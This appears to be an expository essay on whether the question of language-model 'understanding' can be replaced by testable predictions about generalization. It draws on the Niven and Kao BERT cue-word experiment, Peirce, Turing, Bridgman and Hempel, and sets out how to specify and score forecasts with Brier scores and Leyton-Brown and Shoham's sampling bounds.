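# Replacing the question of whether AI understands with testable predictions about generalization

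## The dispute over understanding and the proposal to replace it

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since these programs began to answer questions and hold conversations, researchers in AI, philosophy and cognitive science have argued over whether they understand anything they process. One proposal is to drop that question and ask directly how a system will behave in conditions nobody has tried yet, since this is mostly what people who work on AI safety or forecast AI capabilities want to know. Opponents think that "understanding" names something real inside a system, and that knowing whether it is there makes the forecasts better.

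The disagreement starts with how developers build the models. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic that mix in information from the surrounding text, then calculates a probability for every possible next token. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that set its arithmetic, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nothing in this procedure specifies what a word refers to. Yet models trained with this one objective could handle a vast range of tasks, as Keller and Eisenmann recount in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Developers now train models further to follow instructions, match the preferences of human raters and write out intermediate steps before answering.

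*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys the argument that followed. Those who credit the models with understanding point to the models' fluency and their scores on language comprehension tests, where the largest models of the time often matched or beat people. Opponents reply that predicting words teaches a model the form of a language but not its meaning. A model can use the word "tickle" correctly, but it has never felt a tickle. Opponents also argue that people are easy to fool, since a simple chatbot called Eliza persuaded users in the 1960s that it understood them.

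Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the dispute to three questions. The first is whether it is a category error to speak of understanding in these models, since links between words are not links between words and experience. The second is whether the models, even without a body, form something like human concepts, meaning internal models of things, situations and causes. The third is whether, if they do not, statistical correlations on this enormous scale could serve the same function. These questions need different evidence. No test score could settle the first, because it is about whether the word "understanding" applies to such systems at all. The second is about the models' internal workings, and the third is about their performance. The proposal keeps only the third.

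In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language, whether some model trained only on text could ever "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer report this as a split among 480 people, the number who completed the survey. But the percentages cover only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, and they exclude anyone who took no side.

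The organizers deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. So the even split may reflect disagreement about the models or about what the word means, and the results don't show which. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images and other data. Only 36% thought text-only tests could measure understanding even in principle, so some respondents accepted that a model could learn to understand language from text but doubted that a text test would reveal it. The survey predates ChatGPT, and opinion may have changed since.

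### An argument test and its cue words

A 2019 experiment shows how the question can be replaced in practice. It tested BERT, a 2018 model that learned by filling in missing words. Keller and Eisenmann call BERT an early predecessor of modern language models. Its scores are little guide to what today's systems can do, but the experiment's method remains much more relevant.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, gave BERT a claim and a reason for it, and tested whether it could choose the correct one of two warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that leads from the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would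 make the reason support the opposite claim. Guessing gives 50%. BERT's best run out of 20 reached 77%, and its median was 71%. People without special training averaged just under 80%.

Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the items do not supply the knowledge about search engines and monopolies that a solver needs. They looked at the items that were easiest for BERT and noticed that certain words in the warrants, above all "not", hinted at the correct answer. Across the whole dataset, "not" appears in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and choosing that warrant is right 61% of the time. In the test set, choosing it is right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

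Niven and Kao then removed parts of the items. Given only the two warrants, with no argument to complete, BERT still reached 71% in its best run. Adding back the reason raised the best run to 75%, and adding back the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao add both gains to the 71% to get 77%, and conclude that cues explain BERT's entire performance. This calculation is not rigorous, because the best runs of separately trained models need not add up in this way.

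In a better-controlled experiment, Niven and Kao added a copy of every item with the claim negated. The reason and the two warrants stay the same, but the wrong warrant becomes the right answer in the copy, because it was designed to support the opposite claim. Any rule that ignores the claim therefore picks the same warrant both times and is right exactly once. If "not" marks the right answer in a share *p* of the originals, it does so in 1 − *p* of the copies, which averages to one half for any *p*. After training on the original items, BERT averaged 50% on the altered test, and its best run reached 53%. Training on negated items as well raised accuracy above chance, which Niven and Kao attributed to further regularities linking claims with warrants. The result therefore depends on the training data as much as on the test.

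There was no agreed test for whether BERT understands arguments. Researchers could, however, test whether its accuracy would hold up when these cues no longer revealed the answer, and it did not. Someone who thinks understanding requires a body and someone who thinks it consists in using words correctly can agree beforehand on what score would count as holding up. The narrower question also guards against overstatement. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension", but failure on one altered test doesn't support a claim that strong.

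Replacing the question also loses something. The new question refers to "these cues", so somebody had to find the cues before anyone could ask it. If BERT had passed, the result would have ruled out only the shortcuts that the alteration removed, and Mitchell and Krakauer expect that many subtle ones remain undetected in the standard tests. The score also does not show what BERT would have needed to do well. Some reasons for caring about understanding do not concern accuracy. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that people may one day want to hold artificial agents accountable for what they say, and that this might require the agents to understand it.

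Later models ran into similar trouble. Keller and Eisenmann describe tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so forms a false belief about what is inside. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, could pass this test. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, the model's answers did not reflect the changed belief. Ullman inferred that such models probably lack a theory of mind. Other researchers then found that many of these errors disappeared once the text spelled out what transparency implies. Researchers could have predicted this improvement from the more specific description that the model goes wrong when it must work out for itself what a person can see, but not from the conclusion that it has no theory of mind.

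The models have since improved, and by 2025 they were performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. But in *Machine understanding* (2026), a review of what the term could mean for AI, Chen, Grimm and colleagues report that even top models overfit to popular tests and struggle when the data change slightly.

### Terms for talking about new cases

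*Generalization* is performance on cases that were not in the training data. A program that sorts product reviews into positive and negative generalizes if it also works on reviews of products launched after it was trained. For decades researchers tested this by splitting a single dataset at random and holding part of it back, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues explain in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022). The held-back cases are new, but they come from the same source and share its accidental patterns, which is how BERT could score well on arguments that were not in its training data.

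A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a system and the cases on which it is later used. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to estimate poverty from satellite images with labelled examples from Nigeria and is then used in Malawi. Formally, the probability *p*(*x*, *y*) of an input *x* with correct answer *y* differs between the two sets of cases. Since *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*), the change can be in the mix of inputs, in which answer is correct for a given input, or in both. The altered argument test changed the mix of items but not the logic of each item. Cases beyond the kind a system was fitted to are *out-of-distribution*. The term also applies to cases unlike those used to develop a method of predicting the system.

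*Robustness* means keeping the same performance when irrelevant features of a task change. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) includes grammar errors, dialects and speakers among the features that should make no difference. A robust program, for example, answers a question equally well with or without a grammar error. *Transfer* is success on one kind of task carrying over to another, as when a model trained to follow instructions on one set of tasks does well on a different set. A *failure mode* is a recurring kind of error, together with the conditions that cause it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) mentions image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Such a classifier is likely to mislabel a duck standing on grass.

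### The two positions

The *prediction-only position* is the view that safety and forecasting need predictions about generalization but not verdicts on understanding. A verdict here is any judgment of whether, or how well, a system understands something. The strongest short argument for the position is that if a verdict changes what we expect the system to do, we can state that expectation and test it, and if it does not, the verdict has no bearing on whether to release, restrict or rely on the system. The idea descends from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question of whether machines can think with a behavioural test. The philosopher Philipp Koralus takes a related view, that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about.

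Safety work lacks such predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have difficulty predicting what their models will do, and the safeguards they add after initial training may not hold across all inputs. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) compares AI agents with cars. A few tests can establish that a car is safe, because it will behave much the same on other roads. Nobody can assume this of an AI agent, and a few serious deviations may make an apparently safe agent unsafe. Predictions about new situations are therefore valuable, but difficult to obtain from behaviour alone.

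The *structural position* holds that "understanding" names internal organization that matters for prediction and oversight. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *Why We Care About Understanding* that two agents with the same track record can differ internally in ways that determine how they will cope with novelty. They argue that people speak of understanding because it is an efficient proxy for competence that survives unfamiliar conditions, and a few probing questions can reveal it sooner than a long record of performance. Freeborn (2026) suggests in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that this organization might be an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities in its target, stays reliably connected to that target and supports prediction. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that if engineers could analyse how language connects to a system's internal model of the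 world, they might predict and control the system better.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a toy example. One program predicts how far an object falls by looking up past measurements in a table. Another computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On a test, the table gets 83% right and the formula 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But only the formula can give an answer for a time that is missing from the table. A defender of the prediction-only position will say that asking about a missing time was enough to distinguish the programs, and that nobody needed to decide which one understands falling objects. A defender of the structural position will answer that we knew to ask about a missing time because we knew that one program was a table.

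Both sides can accept accuracy on new cases as the measure, so evidence can help decide between them. Suppose two forecasters predict, before the test, how several systems with equal past scores will perform under a distribution shift. One sees only the systems' behaviour, and the other also sees their internal organization. If the second forecaster is no more accurate, that supports the prediction-only position. Greater accuracy would support the structural position, but only in part, because defenders of the prediction-only position can use any internal measurement that improves a forecast and still decline to call it understanding. To answer them, the structural side has to show that the useful information concerns the kind of organization "understanding" is supposed to name, such as a coherent model of the domain, and that it predicts better than a cruder internal signal that merely correlates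 with success.

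## The argument that predictions are enough

The argument that predictions are enough has three premises. First, decisions in safety and forecasting depend on what AI systems will do under stated conditions. Second, once predictions about that behavior are fixed, deciding whether a system understands doesn't change any of those decisions. Third, people can make and check the predictions without deciding whether the system understands. If all three are true, safety researchers and forecasters can leave the question of understanding to others.

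Suppose a company is deciding whether to let a model manage hospital appointments. For each option *a*, such as release or delay, it considers every way *b* in which the model might behave. It weights the value of each outcome, *u*(*a*, *b*), by how probable that behaviour is on the evidence *E*, and adds up the results:

value of *a* = Σ P(*b* | *E*, *a*) × *u*(*a*, *b*), summed over every *b*

The company then picks the option with the highest value. Understanding could affect this choice in two ways. It could change *u*, if the same behaviour were better or worse coming from a system that understands. The premise that decisions depend on behaviour excludes this. It could also change the probabilities, unless

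P(behaviour | evidence, verdict) = P(behaviour | evidence).

Statisticians call this conditional independence. Someone who already has the evidence expects the same behaviour after hearing the verdict. If the equation holds and *u* depends only on behaviour, the verdict doesn't change the value of any option, so the company makes the same choice.

The equation can hold for an uninteresting reason. If the verdict follows from the evidence by a fixed rule, such as counting any score above 90% as understanding, then anyone who has the scores can work out the verdict and learns nothing new from hearing it. The same is true of a diagnosis that a doctor works out from a patient's test results. But the equation describes a forecaster with unlimited time and memory, and diagnoses are still useful because nobody can reason from every result at once.

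The equation becomes a much stronger claim if "verdict" means a fact about the system's internal organization, which the evidence may not reveal. In the earlier example, two programs predict how far an object falls, one with a table and the other with a formula. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a program has given good answers for every fall time tested so far, and thinks it equally likely to be of either kind. The forecaster should then give it a 50% chance of answering for a time that is missing from the table. On learning that the program uses the formula, the forecaster should raise this to nearly 100%, so the equation fails. A defender of the prediction-only position can restore the equation by adding the program's code to the evidence, so whether it holds depends on what evidence people have.

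### Peirce, Turing, Bridgman and the language models

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce proposed a rule for clarifying ideas, now known as the pragmatic maxim. Under this rule, our whole idea of a thing is our idea of the effects we think it has that could matter in practice. Peirce applied it to communion wine. Catholics believe that the wine literally becomes blood but keeps all the sensible properties of wine, while Protestants generally believe that it is blood only figuratively. Peirce thought it foolish of them to imagine that they disagreed if they expected the same sensible effects. By the same reasoning, two engineers who expect the same outputs from a model in every situation would be foolish to think they disagree about whether it understands.

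Much depends on which effects count. Peirce includes what would happen in circumstances that are possible but very improbable. Yet he also imagines a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it, and he holds that calling it soft would be an unusual way of speaking but not false. These claims are hard to reconcile, since the diamond would have resisted scratching if anyone had tried. Safety work needs the first claim, which is broader. Engineers deciding whether to give a model access to a power grid want to know what it would do with that access, even if they end up refusing it.

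Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took a similar approach to machines. He declined to define "think" by ordinary usage, because the answer to "Can machines think?" would then depend on an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. People could check this prediction without agreeing on what thinking is.

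But Turing did not offer the game as a definition, since he conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail to pass as a man. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but accepted that we cannot abandon it altogether, because people will disagree about whether the substitute is appropriate. He also compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student really understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a poet why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, which would scan just as well. The poet answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing was willing to treat good answers like this as evidence of understanding, so he still had a use for the concept.

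The physicist Percy Bridgman went further in 1927. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and all the existing gauges broke down. This made him wonder what a concept means where nobody can measure it. He concluded that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations we use to measure it, a view that became known as operationalism. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light are, strictly speaking, two concepts. Scientists may call both "length" if the results agree wherever both methods work, but Bridgman regarded this agreement as only a practical reason to share a name.

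Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, apply this kind of reasoning to language models. They argue that if "real" understanding has no effect on what a system does, it need not concern us, and that asking whether it is present is redundant in most situations. They also doubt that understanding is a single thing. Understanding the word "door" may mean using it correctly in sentences, pointing to a door, realizing that a person who shouts "door!" wants help, or opening the door. A system could do some of these and not others, so a single verdict on whether it understands would combine several predictions that are better made separately.

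Sahlgren and Carlsson still use the word "understand". They imagine a robot doorman that sees a resident carrying heavy boxes, hears a shout and opens the door, and they would find it strange to deny that the robot understood. Their argument that the concept is redundant also holds only if understanding makes no difference to behaviour. Opponents think that the kind of understanding worth caring about does make a difference, in situations that testers have not yet tried.

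### Dropping the word, defining it or staying agnostic

The prediction-only position has three versions. Some would drop the word "understanding" from safety and forecasting and speak only of what systems do. Others would keep the word and define it by performance. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024), for instance, requires good answers on average across a subject and almost no ridiculous ones. A more cautious group would make predictions while staying agnostic about what understanding is and whether models have it. Agnostics have the least to defend, because they need to show only that the answers to those questions don't affect the decisions they face.

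Defining understanding by performance faces the objections that philosophers raised against Bridgman. If a measurement defines a concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether it measures that concept correctly. If researchers had defined understanding arguments as scoring high on the original test that Niven and Kao used, BERT's score would have been enough to show that it understood arguments, and its reliance on cue words would have been irrelevant.

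Some psychologists who adopted operationalism avoided this problem by treating their definitions as partial and provisional. Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding, but he did not deny that hunger is also a feeling. Bridgman later admitted that he had gone too far in equating meanings with operations. Treating a definition as partial avoids the problem but weakens the definition. If a test only indicates understanding, we can again ask whether a system that passes it understands.

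Another objection, from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is that with a separate concept for every measurement, science would have endless concepts of length and temperature and no simple, unified account of nature. In AI, every benchmark would define its own kind of understanding. Hasok Chang replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with the case of Josiah Wedgwood, an 18th-century potter whose kilns were too hot for mercury thermometers. Wedgwood measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, he got an implausible 21,877°F for one furnace. The chemist John Daniell could criticize such figures because people who worked with silver crucibles knew how soon silver melts after it turns bright red. Ordinary heating and melting connected the temperatures mercury could measure to those it couldn't, even without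 a thermometer that covered both.

Chang concludes that we can extend a concept to new conditions if we check connections of this kind. This is useful advice for AI evaluation. Someone who uses scores on short coding exercises to predict how a model will handle a large software project needs evidence that the two are connected, and calling both "coding ability" does not provide that evidence.

The physicist Henry Margenau asked what counts as an operation. If calculations on paper count, operationalism is trivial, but if only laboratory procedures count, it is too restrictive. Bridgman never resolved this. The prediction-only position has the same problem with what counts as evidence. If evidence includes everything anyone could discover about a system's internals, the claim that a verdict on understanding adds nothing is hard to deny, but it tells us little about real forecasts. If evidence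 includes only past answers, the two falling-object programs are a counterexample to that claim.

### Three accounts of what understanding is

Whether a verdict on understanding could improve a forecast also depends on what "understanding" means. *Philosophy of understanding* (Potts, Icard and colleagues, 2021), a section of the report by Bommasani and colleagues, distinguishes three accounts. For internalists, understanding language means retrieving the right internal representations in response to it. For referentialists, it means being in a position to know what would make a sentence true, so words must connect to things in the world. For pragmatists, it means being disposed to use language in the right way, regardless of internal processes.

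The pragmatist account fits naturally with the prediction-only position. Under it, testers need only decide whether the answers they have seen indicate a reliable disposition. Potts and colleagues warn that it is very difficult to agree on the right behaviour. When a system beats estimates of human performance on a language test, researchers generally conclude that the test was flawed, which may mean they had internalism or referentialism in mind all along.

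Pragmatism also has an odd consequence for the independence equation. If a system is disposed to answer correctly across a whole subject, it will almost certainly answer the next question correctly, so knowing whether it understands would be extremely informative. But people can only infer whether it understands from the evidence they already have, and that inference adds nothing to the evidence.

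On the internalist account, researchers can investigate understanding separately from a system's answers, by looking for particular information in a model's internal activity or by altering that activity and observing the effect. Potts and colleagues consider behavioural tests an imperfect measure of understanding in this sense. An unsophisticated system may pass because the tests have gaps, and a system with the right representations may do badly because the questions are badly worded. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, could produce coherent text or nonsense depending on how the prompt was worded. The structural position builds on internalism.

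The best-known example for referentialism is a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps an undersea cable and learns the patterns in two people's messages so well that it can impersonate one of them, though it has never encountered their world. Bender and Koller expect it to give itself away eventually, for instance when its correspondent asks how to fend off a bear with sticks. Sahlgren and Carlsson think it might answer well if it had also read twenty years of internet traffic, and Potts and colleagues are more optimistic about an octopus that also receives digital images, audio and sensor readings. These are all claims about behaviour, so a defender of the prediction-only position can test them without first deciding what it takes for a word to refer to a bear.

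Leyton-Brown and Shoham reject internalism and referentialism as too ill-defined to apply rigorously. Phrases like "the right representations" are ill-defined, but researchers can fix this by specifying in advance which representation they are looking for and what they expect it to do.

### How well the premises hold up

Some decisions, such as whether to hold a system accountable for what it says, do not depend on behaviour alone. Moral standing raises further questions, but Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, points out that understanding and moral status are different, so a verdict on understanding would not settle them. The argument does not cover these cases, but it still applies to most decisions about safety and forecasting.

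The premise that a verdict changes nothing has a more serious problem, because it assumes a full set of predictions, which nobody ever has. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different 20-token inputs. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. To predict anything about the rest, they must assume something about how the model produces its answers.

Moore observes that people routinely assume that others represent things much as they do. When Alisha writes that she is unhappy and Bowen asks why, she doesn't need to look inside his head to conclude that he understood. Moore says we cannot assume this similarity in language models, and he expects them to make unknown mistakes unless we can examine their representations. This is a good reason to look inside models, but a weaker reason to declare whether they understand. Telling people that a model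 "understands" would encourage them to assume the similarity that Moore says we cannot take for granted.

Checking predictions is straightforward without a verdict on whether the system understands. Making them is harder, because testers have to choose which of the 10⁹⁴ inputs to try, and for that they need a hypothesis about what the system has learned. Turing's examiner asks about a winter's day because a student who had only memorized the sonnet could recite the line but not defend it. Niven and Kao likewise altered their test to check their suspicion that BERT was relying on cue words. Their hypothesis was more useful than a verdict that BERT does not understand arguments, because they could not have used that verdict to decide what to change.

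General doubts about understanding also played a part, since they prompted the search for cues. Forecasters can therefore work without settling whether an AI understands, but it is much less clear that they can work without hypotheses about the hidden causes of its behaviour.

### The theoretician's dilemma

Psychologists argued about hidden causes long before language models existed. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, quotes the behaviourist B. F. Skinner on chains in which an observable event produces an inner state, which then produces an observable response. If the event determines the state and the state determines the response, then the event determines the response, and psychologists can study that connection directly without considering the state.

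Hempel extended this reasoning into a dilemma about all theoretical terms, meaning words for things we cannot observe directly. Their purpose is to connect observations. Terms that do not serve this purpose are unnecessary, and so are terms that do, because a law linking the observations directly could replace them.

One of his examples is the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks in it, which has exceptions, since some wood sinks and a hollow iron sphere can float. We get a better law from specific gravity, which is weight divided by volume, *s* = *w*/*v*. A solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. A hollow iron sphere that weighs 400 grams and has a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres has *s* = 0.4 grams per cubic centimetre, while water has *s* = 1, so the sphere floats. But we could compare weight divided by volume for the sphere and the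 water without mentioning specific gravity.

Most theoretical terms have no such definition, but a theorem by the logician William Craig shows that we can do without them in another sense. Suppose a theory lets us deduce observation *O*₂ from observation *O*₁. Then it implies the sentence "if *O*₁, then *O*₂", which contains no theoretical terms. Together, all the purely observational sentences that the theory implies let us make every deduction from observation to observation that the theory allowed. Craig found a mechanical way to turn this collection of sentences into a system of axioms, under conditions that Hempel thought practically any scientific theory would meet.

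Hempel nonetheless thought that scientists should keep their theoretical terms. Craig's method always produces infinitely many axioms, which amount to little more than a list of the theory's observable consequences. Nobody could work with such a list or get new ideas from it. The same would be true of a list of a language model's outputs for every input.

His other reason concerns induction, in which evidence makes a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. He imagines a small theory about white phosphorus. It smells like garlic, burns the skin, and dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether. It also bursts into flame in air warmer than 30°C. Each of the first five symptoms also occurs in other substances that lack some of the rest. The theory's laws let us deduce these symptoms once we know that something is white phosphorus, but they don't let us deduce from the symptoms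 that it is white phosphorus. We therefore can't use the theory to deduce one observation from another, and Craig's replacement for it has no empirical content. Yet a chemist who finds a lump with all five symptoms can infer that it is probably white phosphorus, and predict that it will catch fire in a room hotter than 30°C.

According to the theory, white phosphorus always ignites in these conditions, so if the symptoms make it 90% likely that the lump is white phosphorus, they make a fire at least 90% likely. The chemist can then report P(fire | symptoms) ≥ 0.9 without mentioning phosphorus. Similarly, a forecast of the form P(behaviour | evidence) can omit "understanding", or any other theoretical term, even if the forecaster needed that term to reach it.

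A defender of the prediction-only position can correctly reply that someone who had watched many such lumps burn would not need the theory, but safety researchers often have to predict behaviour in conditions where nobody has watched anything comparable. Philosophers have since disagreed about whether Hempel's example proves that induction logically requires theoretical terms, and the answer depends partly on how one defines inductive support. Hempel publicly abandoned his general picture of scientific theories in the 1960s, though Lutz (2024), in *On Hempel on Hempel*, argues that his new view of theoretical terms was the same as the old one.

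Hempel also discusses the philosopher Frank Ramsey's method for removing a term from a theory. Instead of using the term "white phosphorus", we say that there is some property such that anything with it smells like garlic, burns the skin and so on. The name disappears, but as Hempel points out, we are still asserting that the property exists. Similarly, if a forecaster avoids the word "understanding" but expects a model to solve new problems because of whatever enables it to explain its answers, the forecaster has dropped only the name and still assumes that the model has the property.

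Hempel's reasons support theoretical terms in general, but "understanding" needs its own justification. It would need to work as "white phosphorus" does. Signs of understanding, such as explaining an answer and coping with a reworded question, would have to occur together often enough that we could use some of them to predict another we hadn't checked. We rely on this with people, but it may not hold for language models. For instance, GPT-3.5 succeeded with the mislabelled bag of popcorn but failed when the bag was transparent.

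## What a testable prediction about generalization must state

A forecaster can avoid the word "understanding" and still say nothing that anyone could check. Take the claim that a model can add and will cope with longer numbers. If it later gets 80% of long sums right, its admirers can say that it coped and its critics can say that it did not. To prevent this, the forecaster has to state seven things in advance:

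| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System, prompt and tools | A named version of the model, asked "What is A + B? Write just the answer", with no calculator or code |
| Reference cases | 1,000 random sums of two five-digit numbers, of which it got 99% right |
| Shift | Both numbers now have 20 digits |
| Measure | Share of 1,000 new sums with every digit right, counting unfinished answers as wrong |
| Threshold | At least 95% |
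| Probability | 60% |
| Scoring rule | Brier score |

A prediction must state whether the model can use tools. Otherwise, someone defending the prediction can turn them on after the model fails. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to calculate the sum.

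The prompt can matter too. Bie and colleagues tried several prompts and found none that significantly improved on the one in the table. But Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that the prompt affected the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model whose developers have published versions from successive stages of its training. The final version was 6.2 percentage points more accurate on sums of up to six digits when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning than when it asked only for the answer. This comparison excludes problems on which the model did not finish both responses, and with six-digit numbers it often kept reasoning without stopping. Counting those unfinished responses as wrong could change the result, so the definition of the measure must specify how to treat them.

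A prediction must also define what counts as a right answer. Bie and colleagues delete any commas from the answer and look for the string of digits closest to the true sum. If that sum is 1234, their rule accepts "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" and rejects "1 234" because of the space.

Without reference cases, nobody can say what the numbers are longer than, or whether 95% would be a decline. The shift must also be specific. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it splits long numbers into three-digit tokens. If one person tests "longer numbers" with 20 digits and another uses 21, they could therefore get different results.

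Setting a threshold in advance stops people from deciding after the test how large a decline matters. The threshold also has to allow for chance, because a test score only estimates how the system would do on all questions of that kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that developers rarely report this uncertainty for question-and-answer tests. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 95% would miss a 95% threshold in roughly half of all tests. The prediction should therefore specify whether the threshold applies to the score on a particular test or to the model's true accuracy.

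Finally, a prediction must state a probability, because a forecaster who says only that the model "will" succeed can dismiss a failure as bad luck. The probability shows how surprised the forecaster should be by the result, and a scoring rule uses it to calculate a penalty.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A single prediction can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because an event with a probability of 80% fails to happen one time in five. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 60% of models pass a certain test, someone who says "60%" about every model is calibrated but can't help anyone choose between them.

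The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. For each prediction, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference over *N* predictions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

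Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each forecast whether ten models will reach a threshold, and six of the models do. Ana says 60% for all ten and scores (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. Ben says 80% for five models, of which four succeed, and 40% for the other five, of which two succeed. He scores (4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²)/10 = 0.20. Carla uses the same two groups as Ben but says 100% for the first and 0% for the second. She is wrong about three models and scores 0.30. Ana and Ben are both calibrated, but Ben does better because he can tell which models are more likely to succeed. Carla can tell this just as well, but she is so overconfident that she does worse than Ana, who doesn't distinguish between the models at all.

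The squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the penalty they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on *p*, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting *p* = *q*. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between *p* and *o* would encourage exaggeration. A forecaster who believed the probability was 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%.

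Some events are easier to predict than others, so weather forecasters compare their scores with those of a simple baseline. Ben's score is about 17% better (1 − 0.20/0.24) with Ana's forecasts as the baseline. For predictions about generalization, a natural baseline is to assume that a system will do as well after the shift as on the reference cases. A forecaster who can't beat this baseline has not shown any knowledge of how the system generalizes.

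### Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test

Anyone scoring a prediction about true accuracy has to judge from a limited number of questions whether the system reached the threshold. Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate how strong a conclusion a sample can support. Their calculations hold whether or not one accepts their definition of understanding.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham define a *domain* as a set of questions *Q*, a probability distribution Δ over them, a set of possible answers *A*, and a scoring function *S* that gives each answer to each question a score from 0 to 1. They call any answer that scores 0 "ridiculous". The distribution can give more weight to questions that are common, important or difficult. The answers include "I don't know", which would score close to 0 for 1 + 1 but could score highly for a question that experts have been unable to settle.

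A system understands the domain if it meets two conditions on questions drawn from Δ:

- its mean score is at least the passing grade, for example 0.7
- the probability of a ridiculous answer is no higher than a set limit, which is much smaller

The second condition is needed because a high average can hide rare but disastrous errors. For example, a medical system that answers 99 questions perfectly and recommends a poison for the hundredth has a mean score of 0.99.

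One way to set the limit is to choose how many answers in a row should include no ridiculous ones. If *r* is the probability of a ridiculous answer, the chance of getting none in 100 answers is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰. For this to be at least 95%, *r* can be no higher than about 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000.

Testers draw *n* questions independently from Δ and calculate which true values are compatible with the results. If the observed average is *x*, the distance to a possible true value *y* is

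*d*(*x*, *y*) = *x* ln(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*))

The bounds are the lowest and highest values of *y* for which *d*(*x*, *y*) is at most ln(1/δ)/*n*, where δ is the accepted risk of error.

Suppose a system averages 0.9 on 100 questions, and the testers accept a 5% risk. They keep any true mean whose distance from 0.9 is at most ln(1/0.05)/100, or about 0.030. A true mean of 0.85 has a distance of 0.011, so they keep it. A true mean of 0.75 has a distance of 0.072, so they reject it. The lowest true mean they keep is about 0.811, so the system's score is high enough to support a passing grade of 0.8 but not one of 0.85.

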